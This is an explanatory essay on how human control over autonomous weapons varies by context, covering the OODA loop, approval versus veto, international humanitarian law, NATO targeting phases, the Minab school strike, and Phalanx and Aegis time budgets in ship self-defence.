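# How human control over autonomous weapons depends on context, from planned strikes to self-defence

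## The OODA loop, forms of human control and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Navies have had some for decades, mostly guns and missiles that protect ships against incoming missiles, and newer types search for targets over land. Governments, armed forces and campaigners disagree about how much control people must keep over such weapons, partly because they often have different situations in mind.

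In a planned strike, staff choose and examine the target before the mission. If the target is a road bridge that carries an enemy's supplies, analysts can spend days studying images of it and counting the traffic by the hour. A lawyer reads the file, a commander signs it, and somebody can still postpone the attack if a line of buses appears on the bridge on the morning of the strike.

The other is the self-defence engagement, the use of force by a unit, ship or base against an attack under way or imminent. For example, a frigate's crew might have well under a minute to respond to a fast, low-flying missile coming over the horizon. If an officer has to study each shot first, the ship's defences may fire too late.

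A rule that a person must decide before the weapon fires has almost no drawback in the bridge case, but it could lead to the loss of the frigate. People still make decisions in the frigate's case, but they make them earlier, both when they settle what the system will treat as a missile and when they switch it on. Dividing the process into steps helps show where the human decisions fall in each case.

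### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, described decision-making as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. A person gathers information, interprets it using what they already know, chooses a course of action and carries it out. They then observe what has changed as a result, and the cycle starts again.

The idea came out of air combat. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd (2018) advised commanders to work at a faster tempo than their opponents or, better, to get inside their opponents' cycle. The work is a set of briefing slides from 1987 that Air University Press published after his death. By the time the slower side has understood the situation and picked a response, the situation has changed and the response no longer fits. Boyd's examples included American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s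 in Korea and the German campaign of 1940 against France. The US Marine Corps adopted the claim in its manual *Warfighting*. Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding “the Loop”*, a law article on drones, quote the manual's statement that the side that consistently completes the cycle faster "gains an advantage that increases with each cycle".

*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) points out that this holds if all else is equal between the opponents, and adds that users of the model are tempted to treat speed as the aim. Boyd himself called orientation, the second step, the most important part of the loop because it shapes how a person observes, decides and acts. By orientation he meant the picture of the world that someone brings to new information, built from inheritance, culture, past experience and unfolding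 events.

For example, two radar operators look at the same blip. One knows that an airliner crosses this stretch of water at about this hour, and the other has just read a warning of an attack. They have observed the same thing, but they will probably decide differently because in the orient step each interprets the blip using what they already know.

The popular drawing of the loop, four arrows in a ring, does not show this. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, notes that Boyd never drew it. In Boyd's own diagram of 1995, lines run from orientation straight to observation and to action, so a well-oriented pilot can act without stopping for a separate decision. Lines also run back to observation from the later steps. As a result, Blaha notes in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, a paper for NATO's research organisation, a person at the "decide"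 step can choose to do nothing yet and look again. The planner of the bridge strike does this every time she orders another drone pass, but the frigate's crew mostly has no time to do so.

### From the loop to the functions of a weapon

A weapon system has to detect an object, identify it, select it as a target and engage it. These functions match fairly well with Boyd's steps and with a model from engineering psychology. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each of its four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation.

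| Boyd's step | Stage of automation | Weapon function | Planned strike on a bridge | Missile closing on a ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information acquisition | Detect | Drones and satellites photograph the bridge over several days | Radar picks up a low, fast track |
| Orient | Information analysis | Identify | Analysts work out who uses the bridge, and when | Software compares the track's speed, height and course with stored values |
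| Decide | Decision selection | Select | A commander approves the target, the weapon and the hour | An officer or the software picks the track to fire at |
| Act | Action implementation | Engage | An aircrew releases a bomb, which steers itself to the bridge | A gun or interceptor missile fires |

The stages overlap in time, and Marra and McNeil report that even supporters of the four-stage model admit it is a gross oversimplification. It is still useful for sorting weapons, because it separates systems that people tend to lump together. A guided bomb automates much of the last stage, but few people would call it an autonomous weapon, since a person chose the target. A decision-support system (software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person keeps formal authority to attack) automates much of the first two stages and may automate part of the third. A ship's defensive gun in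 automatic mode automates all four.

A person who keeps the "decide" step can still lose important parts of control, because errors in earlier steps carry forward through the loop. Marra and McNeil use the programmer's phrase "garbage in, garbage out", because a machine that observes badly has fewer and worse options later. The same is true of a person who relies on a machine's observations to decide. Parasuraman and colleagues make the related point that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, an officer who approves a target on a screen is doing a different job from an analyst who found that target by looking.

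The mapping is weakest in its second row, because "identify" covers much less than Boyd's "orient". A weapon identifies by checking sensor readings against a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that it treats as marking a target. The check can establish that a track is fast, low and inbound, but not that a ceasefire began an hour ago, unless somebody has built that information into the system. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably supplement the human role in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace it. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) takes up this worry and warns that opaque software trained on past data may speed up sense-making while adding new confusion.

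Johnson and Raska write mainly about command, where the situation is ambiguous and an opponent's intentions matter. Their argument is weaker for a gun that fires only at objects skimming the waves straight towards the ship at close to the speed of sound, because very little except a missile behaves like that. The argument is stronger the more the target resembles other things in the area.

Marra and McNeil also use the loop to define autonomy. The more a machine can observe, orient, decide and act on its own, the more autonomous it is, and its degree of autonomy can differ from step to step. They divide autonomy into three traits and illustrate them with an imaginary robot, Hal, that meets a boulder on a road.

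- *Independence* is how seldom an operator has to step in. Hal might steer round the boulder unaided, or stop and ask permission.
- *Adaptability* is how well the machine copes with surroundings that its designers did not foresee. If Hal cannot detect boulders, it needs a human driver in a quarry.
- *Discretion* is how far the machine may change its plan. Hal normally considers only moves with a 90 per cent chance of success. A more assertive Hal, finding itself stuck, would lower that bar and try a jump with an 80 per cent chance.

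By this measure, a ship's automatic gun is an odd case. It needs no operator for the few seconds that matter, but it can handle only one kind of problem and is not allowed to change its plan. The definition of an autonomous weapon at the start of this section depends only on whether the weapon selects and engages targets independently, so it covers both the gun and a future drone that hunts for people across a city. The definition is therefore not enough to determine how much control a weapon needs.

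### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

People can control such weapons in roughly three ways, and many systems combine them.

Under *human approval*, the weapon cannot fire until a person agrees to that engagement. Military writers often call this having a human "in the loop". Under *human veto*, usually called "on the loop", the weapon fires unless a supervising person stops it in time. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* gives the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, as an example. With *limits set in advance*, people control the weapon by fixing the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements before it is activated.

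Marra and McNeil reproduce a well-known ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which approval and veto are adjacent levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, then fewer options, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ only in whether it informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human.

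The step from 5 to 6 may be small in a calm control room, but it matters when an officer is distracted, unsure or slow and doesn't respond in time. A system that needs approval then holds its fire, which puts the ship at risk, while a system that a human can only veto shoots, which endangers anything it has wrongly identified.

How often the human will be too late depends on the time budget, which is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work. As an example with invented but reasonable numbers, suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second, the ship's radar first detects it 15 kilometres away, and the defences cannot stop it once it is within 3 kilometres. The missile covers the 12 kilometres between those points in 40 seconds, and all four steps of the loop must fit into that time. An alert officer could approve a shot in 40 seconds. At three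 times the speed the budget drops to about 13 seconds, and if several missiles arrive together the officer must divide that time among them. When the budget is too short for a human to approve a shot, requiring approval leaves the ship undefended. With slightly less time, a veto is useless too, because nobody can notice an error, understand it and press a button before the gun fires.

Sheridan's scale describes how a person and a computer interact around the moment of execution, so it leaves out limits set in advance. Suppose two weapons are both at level 7, meaning that they fire and then report. One may engage only missile-like tracks within 2 kilometres of the ship, for the ten minutes that the captain has it switched on. The other may attack any vehicle that resembles a tank, anywhere in a district, all week. Almost everybody in the debate would treat these weapons differently, even though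 they have the same score.

There is a good case for accepting control in advance, because people reason better with time and colleagues than in eight seconds with an alarm sounding. An officer with only those seconds sees just what the sensors show, so another human check may add little except delay. In Boyd's terms, people have already oriented themselves and made most of their decisions, which are built into the target profile and the limits.

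Those who want a human judgement at the moment of attack reply that a judgement made in advance can become outdated. A person who sets limits decides about a kind of object, without having seen the particular one that the weapon will hit. Between activation and firing, a civilian aircraft can stray off course, or a crew can climb out of a tank to surrender. Boyd's loop works because orientation keeps updating, and a human judgement at the moment of attack would, in effect, involve someone who can still update it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by an American officer, argues for "meaningful human control" of military AI. On its own, that popular phrase doesn't specify when the control must be exercised, which is much of what the two camps disagree about.

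Human control over an autonomous weapon depends largely on how well the people who activate it can foresee what it will encounter. They can foresee this rather well for a gun that runs for ten minutes on the open sea, but mostly can't for a weapon that loiters for hours above a town. The difference depends on which decision the machine takes over, how much time there is, and what else is present that the weapon could hit by mistake. Diplomats at the United Nations summarise the same idea in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

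### What the law requires of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules matter most for weapons that select targets.

*Distinction* means that a party may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* means that those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least reduce civilian harm. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

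States wrote these duties into Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, with precautions in Article 57. The United States has never ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that customary law contains parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities, and that these apply in civil wars as well as wars between states.

All three rules apply to "attacks", a term that legally includes defensive acts. Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* quotes the definition from Article 49: "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A frigate that fires at an incoming missile is therefore carrying out an attack, just as the aircraft over the bridge is, and the rules still apply when it acts in self-defence. Similarly, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held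 in 2001, in a passage of the Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez case that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, that who first used force is irrelevant to whether an unlawful attack on civilians occurred.

The ICRC explains that the Article 49 definition belongs to a group of rules covering both warfare that may affect civilians on land and attacks from the sea or air against objectives on land. A warship that fires at something above the open ocean therefore falls largely outside those rules, though this does not make an airliner a lawful target. Article 57 has a separate paragraph for operations at sea and in the air, which requires all "reasonable" precautions to avoid civilian losses, and customary law applies there too.

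The term "self-defence" can confuse because lawyers use it for two different things. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of a *state* to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. It helps to settle whether a country may use force, and a government invokes it, normally by writing to the Security Council. *Unit* self-defence is the authority of a commander on the spot to protect a ship, aircraft or patrol against an attack that is happening or about to happen. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may use force, usually set out this authority, and the commander need not consult the government first. Lawyers dispute whether it derives from Article 51 or has a separate legal basis.

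Neither kind of self-defence settles whether the ship may lawfully fire at a particular object under IHL. A state with an excellent claim under Article 51 can still bomb the wrong building, and a captain entitled to protect the crew must still take care to identify a radar track. Outside an armed conflict, IHL does not apply, and the captain has to rely on the law of self-defence, which has its own tests of necessity and proportionality. Proportionality in self-defence compares the response with the threat, while in IHL it compares harm to civilians with military advantage.

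The time available affects how much checking the law requires, because attackers must do only what is "feasible" to verify a target. Protocol I does not define the word. The 1980 UN protocol on incendiary weapons describes feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones, and Britain adopted the same reading when it ratified Protocol I. The duty to verify is therefore the same in both of the opening cases, but it requires very different amounts of work. Staff who have days before bombing the bridge can fairly be expected to look again, check the traffic and ask who lives nearby. With 13 seconds left, people may only be able to check the track's speed, height and course, and whether it answers an identification signal.

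Having little time to decide does not by itself excuse whatever follows. The duty to take feasible precautions falls on those who plan an attack as well as on the operator, and earlier decisions largely determine how much time the operator has. Other people chose to sail close to a civil air route, wrote the target profile, and decided whether the system would need approval to fire that day or would fire unless vetoed. They had hours, sometimes years, to make those choices, so much more was feasible for them than for the officer with 13 seconds.

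## Planned strikes: how NATO targeting spreads human decisions over time

A NATO staff that wanted to destroy the bridge would follow the six-phase procedure in *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's doctrine for choosing targets and deciding how to act on them. The current edition dates from November 2021. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments meet, first approves broad target sets, such as ground forces or transport. It also sets the level of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) it will permit in the operation.

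The table shows the main decisions in each phase. NATO does not use Boyd's terms here, so the last column is only a rough match.

| Phase | Who decides | What they know | Legal check | OODA step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander of the joint task force | The aims of the campaign and the enemy's general make-up | Staff may plan destruction only of military objectives | Orient |
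| 2. Target development | A validation board under the commander or a delegate | What an object is, where it is and what it does for the enemy | Distinction | Observe, orient |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons and damage specialists, who only recommend | The likely effects of each weapon on the target and its surroundings | Choice of weapons and methods that spare civilians | Orient |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander, with a coordination board | The target file, the proposed weapon and the damage estimate | Proportionality | Decide |
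| 5. Planning and execution | The assigned headquarters, the unit and the aircrew | Weather, route and recent intelligence, but sometimes little about the scene itself | Feasible precautions, and the duty to cancel or suspend | Act, after a smaller loop |
| 6. Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff, then the commander | Images and reports of the damage, often incomplete | Whether the strike was lawful, and whether another would be | Observe |

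### The six phases in the bridge case

In phase 1, the commander turns political aims into military ones, such as cutting the enemy's supplies in the north, and issues guidance on how to pursue them. Nobody need have a specific target, such as a particular bridge, in mind yet. The law already limits these plans. Roorda (2015) explains in *NATO's Targeting Process* that staff may link an effect such as "destroy" only to military objectives, though they may plan to "inform" civilians.

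Most of the choosing happens in phase 2. Analysts study the enemy's supply system as a whole, because destroying the bridge achieves little if lorries can use a ford two kilometres away. This analysis can take many months, according to *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. Staff then vet the target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the bridge serves the purpose recorded in its file. After that they validate it by asking whether an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's aims, and what would happen if they left the bridge alone.

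A bridge that carries both army lorries and buses needs particular care. Under NATO doctrine, if staff doubt whether an object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, they should presume that it is not. The law also requires attackers choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage to pick the one they can attack with the least expected danger to civilians. Validated targets go on a joint target list or, if attacks on them need special conditions, on a restricted list. A separate no-strike list covers protected places.

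In phase 3, specialists work out which weapon would bring down the bridge and what else it might damage. Roorda points out that at this stage planners would also consider any weapon that selects its own targets, and would reject it if it could not meet the legal and military requirements of the job.

The commander then decides, using the damage estimate to help judge proportionality. NATO's doctrine is explicit that the estimate does not replace that judgement. If the expected harm exceeds what the commander may approve, the decision goes to a higher authority. Contributing countries can also refuse to let their forces take part. The approved target list is a formal order to engage those targets.

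During phase 5, the unit that receives the order repeats much of this work in more detail, examining the direction and hour of the attack and the habits of civilians nearby. It cannot rely on the commander's approval alone, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack also binds those who carry it out. In phase 6, the results feed into the next round of planning. Ekelhof warns that civilian harm may not be visible from the air and that someone may have to visit the site to establish it.

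### Control through the whole process

Roorda and Ekelhof both use this process to criticise a common view that humans are out of the loop once an autonomous weapon picks its own target.

Roorda starts from IHL, which requires lawful results but does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. People can secure lawful results through the weapon's abilities or through the way they use it. Every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can influence its direct violent effects. A sniper reaches it by pulling the trigger. With a cruise missile that its operators can reprogramme in flight, it comes some time after launch. If people send out a platform to find and attack enemy tanks in a certain area, they pass the point of no return when they launch the platform, even if it doesn't fire for another hour.

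Roorda thinks scrutiny should focus on the decision to pass this point. Whoever makes it must judge whether the expected effects will be lawful. To do so, they must understand the situation, the weapon, the accuracy of the intelligence, the applicable rules, and how things might change before the weapon takes effect. A commander who is not convinced should postpone or cancel the attack, or find ways to reduce the uncertainty. Roorda lists many, such as choosing types of target that do not resemble anything civilian in the area, shrinking the area, shortening the operation or setting up a cordon. A fairly crude tank-hunting weapon might therefore be acceptable in an empty desert. Commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one, because they find its behaviour harder to predict.

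Ekelhof is more concerned with where in the process people select targets. NATO staff do much of this in phase 2, before anyone fires a weapon, although many participants in the debate treat selection as something that happens in the weapon. Some practitioners estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Anyone who looks only at the weapon misses most of the human decisions and some of the ways people can lose control of them, for instance if analysts rely too heavily on software that proposes targets.

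Ekelhof's view is less reassuring than Roorda's. A long chain of decisions gives many people a chance to catch a mistake, but each decision also limits what the next person can do, and it may become unclear who is accountable. Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of the analysis because nobody uses an elaborate targeting process there.

Both are right that a weapon can select its target after launch and still be under a good deal of human control. But Roorda's own description of the process suggests that this control is weaker than planners' control over the bridge strike. Roorda explains that at any time, staff have some fully examined targets, such as a particular vehicle at a particular place, and some approved classes of target, such as enemy vehicles of a given type. When somebody spots a member of an approved class, staff must normally gather more data about it, and someone with the authority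 to approve the engagement has to agree.

People control the tank-hunting platform only through limits set in advance, without having examined the particular tank it will hit. States disagree about whether such limits can provide enough human control.

### What the pilot can verify

The last human act in an ordinary planned strike can involve little judgement. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on an overcast night with heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite navigation to steer themselves to set coordinates.

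Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons, a damage estimate and the weather forecast. The estimated risk to civilians is low if the pilot follows the prescribed precautions. In the air, the pilot works through a sequence that NATO calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, but most of these steps require very little of the pilot on this mission.

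Finding the compound means flying to where the bombs can reach it. Fixing it normally means confirming its identity with sensors, but the pilot typically cannot see it through the cloud and relies on the aircraft's systems and the staff who validated the target. The compound does not move, so it needs little tracking. Intelligence officers, lawyers and a commander have already completed most of the "target" step, and when the risk to civilians is low, the pilot often doesn't need to ask for approval again. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. Afterwards, staff may learn little more than whether the bomb hit the coordinates.

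The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. The pilot can presumably check the coordinates against the package and confirm that the aircraft is in the right place, but cannot tell whether soldiers still use the compound or a family has taken shelter there.

Under the usual labels this is human approval, since no bomb falls until the pilot presses the switch. Ekelhof quotes the campaign group Article 36, which holds that someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense. Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about the pilot, who at least knows what the target is and what the bomb should do to it. Ekelhof considers it better to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. This control is *distributed* across many people in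 different phases.

This strike would comply with a rule that a human must approve each attack, which is a problem for anyone who thinks such a rule is enough. The example gives much weaker support to weapons that select their own targets, because people chose this particular compound and the bomb does no selecting. The fact that air forces work this way also does not prove that they should. A supporter of human judgement at the moment of attack could accept all of Ekelhof's description and still conclude that the pilot should have live video of the compound, or should wait for better weather.

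### Dynamic targeting

Staff cannot prepare every target months ahead. Ekelhof reports that NATO members can easily run out of prepared targets within days or at most weeks, as they learned in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. They then have to respond more to targets that emerge during the campaign.

Dynamic targeting is the shortened process for targets that staff find or confirm too late for the full one. NATO normally uses it for operations in the current 24-hour period. Suppose a drone crew sees a mobile missile launcher leave a barn. Missile launchers are an approved type of target, but nobody has a file on this one, and it may be gone in twenty minutes. The staff would go through the same steps as the F-16 pilot, but they would have much more to do at each one.

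- *Find*: the crew detects the vehicle, and staff decide whether it justifies a change of plan.
- *Fix*: they use more sensors to identify and locate it, assess the risks and estimate how long they have.
- *Track*: they keep watching, both to avoid confusing it with another vehicle and to see which civilians come and go.
- *Target*: they check the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians and friendly forces, choose a weapon, and obtain final approval.
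- *Engage*: a unit attacks while others monitor the scene.
- *Assess*: staff examine the result and decide whether they need to attack again.

The 2021 doctrine adds an "exploit" step before the assessment, for opportunities the attack creates. In Boyd's terms, the first three steps are mostly observing and orienting, and the decision comes at the "target" step.

The law is just as strict here, but staff may have only minutes to develop, validate and prioritise a target, which took weeks or months for the bridge. They need quick access to a legal adviser, who has little time to study a file. They still have to estimate collateral damage, probably knowing much less about who lives in the nearby houses. Aircrews may also know less than the F-16 pilot did. According to Ekelhof, they sometimes do not know what type of target they are attacking, or why.

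NATO makes up for some of this by settling questions in advance. Commanders designate certain targets as *time-sensitive*, meaning that they usually warrant an immediate attack once found. A table gives the desired effect for each type of target, who may approve an attack, and how much risk and collateral damage is acceptable. If a target poses a grave enough threat, the commander may accept a higher risk and have forces engage it as soon as they detect it, so long as the attack complies with IHL. These limits are much like those set on an autonomous weapon, except that a person normally still approves the attack on this particular launcher.

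NATO has a separate category, *combat engagement*, for attacks so immediate that neither targeting process is feasible. NATO's targeting procedures also do not restrict self-defence.

Dynamic targeting has an advantage over the planned strike. The staff know far less about the launcher than about the bridge, but their information is only minutes old.

### How a judgement made in advance becomes outdated

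A target file can become outdated between the commander's approval and the weapon's arrival. Ekelhof gives the example of insurgents who use a hospital as a command centre. A week later, the command centre may have moved and local people may have started returning to the building. Staff therefore have to keep updating their intelligence after validating a target.

A failure to do this appears to have led to one of the worst cases of civilian harm involving the United States in recent decades. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more, most of them children, and said US military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the strike. The Jerusalem Post, citing the New York Times, reported that US Central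 Command had taken the target coordinates from outdated data that labelled the school as a military target. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and officials did not know when it was separated from the base. Two sources separately told Reuters (2026) that old targeting data may have been the cause.

In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that the military's target-development software contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. The Pentagon had still not released the results of its investigation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued that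 using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

If these accounts are correct, a long process does not guarantee good control. Vetting is supposed to catch this kind of error, but people seem to have bypassed it. A human decision just before launch might not have helped either, because an officer who looked only at the same file would have seen a military target. A recent image of the site would have been much more likely to prevent the strike, if somebody had examined it while they could still call off the attack.

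The Minab data were years old, but a delay of a few hours can matter too. As a simple model, suppose a check finds no civilians at a target, and civilians then arrive independently and at random, at an average rate *r*. Divide the time *t* since the check into many tiny slices. The chance that nobody arrives in a given slice is slightly less than one, and multiplying these chances gives e^(−rt) for the whole period. The chance that at least one civilian has arrived is therefore 1 − e^(−rt).

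With one arrival every four hours on average, *r* is 0.25 per hour. The chance of at least one arrival is about 2 per cent after five minutes, 12 per cent after 30 minutes, 39 per cent after two hours and 78 per cent after six hours.

These numbers are illustrative. People often arrive together, on a bus or at the start of a shift, and the rate changes during the day. The formula also counts visitors who have already left. If each stayed for an hour on average, the chance of somebody being there at the six-hour mark would be only about 22 per cent. The presence of one civilian does not automatically make an attack unlawful, though it changes what the commander has to weigh. The model is still useful because the result depends only on *r* multiplied by *t*, so planners can reduce the risk by lowering either.

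They lower *t* by checking the target again shortly before impact. If a drone crew checks the bridge five minutes before impact, *t* is five minutes, even if the commander approved the attack three weeks earlier. This works only if somebody can still stop the attack. A crew that sees a bus after releasing the bomb can do nothing unless they can steer the bomb away. *t* should therefore start at the last observation that could have changed the outcome. The F-16 pilot in the rain could hold back the bomb until release but could not see the compound, so somebody else would have had to warn the pilot. A missile that can be redirected in flight lets its operators abort closer to impact, and is most useful if they also have a recent picture of the target.

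The arrival rate, *r*, depends on the target and the hour. Fewer people are likely to turn up unexpectedly at a fenced ammunition depot than at a bridge. *Targeting* (2018), a set of slides on military targeting, includes a sample card for a headquarters with the casualty estimate "D:250, N:12", which apparently means 250 by day and 12 by night. The card allows an attack only at night. In the model, cutting *r* to a tenth reduces the risk after six hours from 78 to about 14 per cent. A cordon or an effective warning can have a similar effect.

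These remedies are harder to apply to a weapon that searches an area after launch. If nobody can see what it finds and call it off, *t* includes the whole search, and people have to limit the search to a short time and a place where few civilians are likely to appear.

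## Warship self-defence: Phalanx, Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

Staff planning to bomb a bridge can check the target again on the morning of the attack, but a warship's crew makes most of its decisions when it sets up the ship's defences, before a missile comes over the horizon. Two American examples of such defences are the Phalanx gun, which is a ship's last line of defence, and Aegis, which connects a ship's radar, computers and longer-range missiles.

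### How Phalanx and Aegis select and engage

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that shares a mount with its own radars. When the search radar detects an object, the computer checks whether it is getting closer, whether its speed is within a set range, and whether its path leads to the ship. If the object meets these criteria, a second radar tracks it and the gun fires dozens of rounds a second. This second radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer adjusts the aim to close the gap between them.

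This target profile is crude. Phalanx does not check for the radio signals that identify friendly aircraft, so a friendly jet flying low and fast straight at the ship could also meet the criteria.

In manual mode, Phalanx recommends firing, but a person must press the button. In automatic mode it fires unaided, though the crew can stop it with a "hold fire" control. Both leaving the gun off and using automatic mode carry risks. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. In the 1991 Gulf War, by the usual account, the Phalanx on USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it fired at a cloud of chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse missiles, and some of its rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri.

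Aegis covers a much larger area and can follow more than a hundred objects at once. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, describes how a crew programs it with "doctrine statements", if-then rules that sort radar tracks by position, course, speed, height and identification signal. A simplified, invented example would treat an unidentified track as hostile if it is inbound, below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. Before a deployment, the crew gathers the characteristics of likely threats in the region and writes statements to match, which they should revise when the ship moves elsewhere.

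The crew also chooses what happens once a track meets the rules. In the most manual setting, an operator orders each step of the engagement. In the middle settings, Aegis works out a firing solution and a person must approve the shot. In the most automatic setting, known as Auto-Special, it fires at whatever meets the rules unless a person stops it. The same ship can therefore switch from human approval to human veto within a day, with limits set in advance in both cases.

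Montgomery reports that the US Navy normally requires human approval before firing. It builds this step into the doctrine statements and backs it up with the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that physically disables the missile launchers.

### How many seconds the crew has

The curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is quite close. By Pythagoras, an antenna at height *h* above a sphere of radius *R* can see the surface out to about √(2*Rh*). The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers replace the Earth's radius with one a third larger, roughly 8,500 kilometres. With height in metres and distance in kilometres, the expression becomes 4.12√*h*. A missile above the surface comes into view earlier, by the same expression applied to its own height, so the two add up:

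distance ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from at most about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second covers it in about 31.

The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Suppose the radar and computers need 10 seconds to detect the missile, establish its track and classify it. The launcher needs another 5 seconds after the order, and the interceptor averages 700 metres a second and must meet the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship. These values are invented but reasonable, and they may overstate the time the crew has to decide. When the cruiser USS Vincennes fired at an airliner in 1988, its missiles took 17 seconds to leave the launcher and 21 more to reach a target about 15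 kilometres away, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to 3 km from the ship | 82 s | 27 s |
| Detection, tracking and classification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Launch | −5 s | −5 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 3 km | −4 s | −4 s |
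| Left for a human decision | 63 s | 8 s |

If an officer needs 15 seconds to study a track and approve a shot, and 5 seconds to stop one that is obviously wrong, then 63 seconds is enough for either, but 8 seconds is enough only for a veto. On these assumptions, the officer can't approve a shot in time against a target faster than about 720 metres a second, or twice the speed of sound, and can't veto one in time above about 1,000. Between those speeds the veto is of little use, because 5 seconds is enough to catch only obvious mistakes.

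The crew would also like time for a second shot in case the first misses. Allowing 5 seconds to see the result and 5 more to launch again cuts the 63 seconds to about 42. The faster missile leaves no time for a second interceptor.

Rough seas or clutter might hide the missile until it is 15 kilometres away. The crew then has about 21 seconds to decide on the slower missile, and no interceptor can meet the faster one 3 kilometres from the ship. Phalanx would be the last resort. It can hit a missile only over roughly the last kilometre or two, which the slower missile crosses in three to seven seconds and the faster one in about one or two. Nobody can usefully approve a shot in that time, so a person has to decide beforehand whether to put the gun in automatic mode.

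A crew can gain time by putting a radar higher up. From an early-warning aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is about 235 kilometres away, which gives more than four minutes even at 900 metres a second. The aircraft's radar may not detect something so small at that distance, but any extra minutes come at the start of the loop, when people are still working out what the object is.

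### Why this is acceptable on the open sea

Few people object to a gun like Phalanx, and for good reasons. It is meant to shoot down missiles, which carry nobody, and little else on the open ocean behaves like a missile. The gun's short range keeps any mistake close to the ship. The crew on board can see much of what the gun might hit and can turn it off. US policy exempts some defensive systems of this kind from the special review that other autonomous weapons need.

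Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, question this acceptance. They count at least 89 armed forces that use air defence systems and argue that decades of automating these systems have turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They think this has quietly lowered the standard of what counts as proper human control, before diplomats have agreed on one.

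Their objection is strongest in complex settings, such as the Persian Gulf in 1988. According to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, 18 commercial air routes crossed the Gulf that year and covered at least half of its navigable waters. More than a thousand airline flights a week passed through. US warships regularly challenged aircraft by radio, and even this could be dangerous. On 8 June, USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

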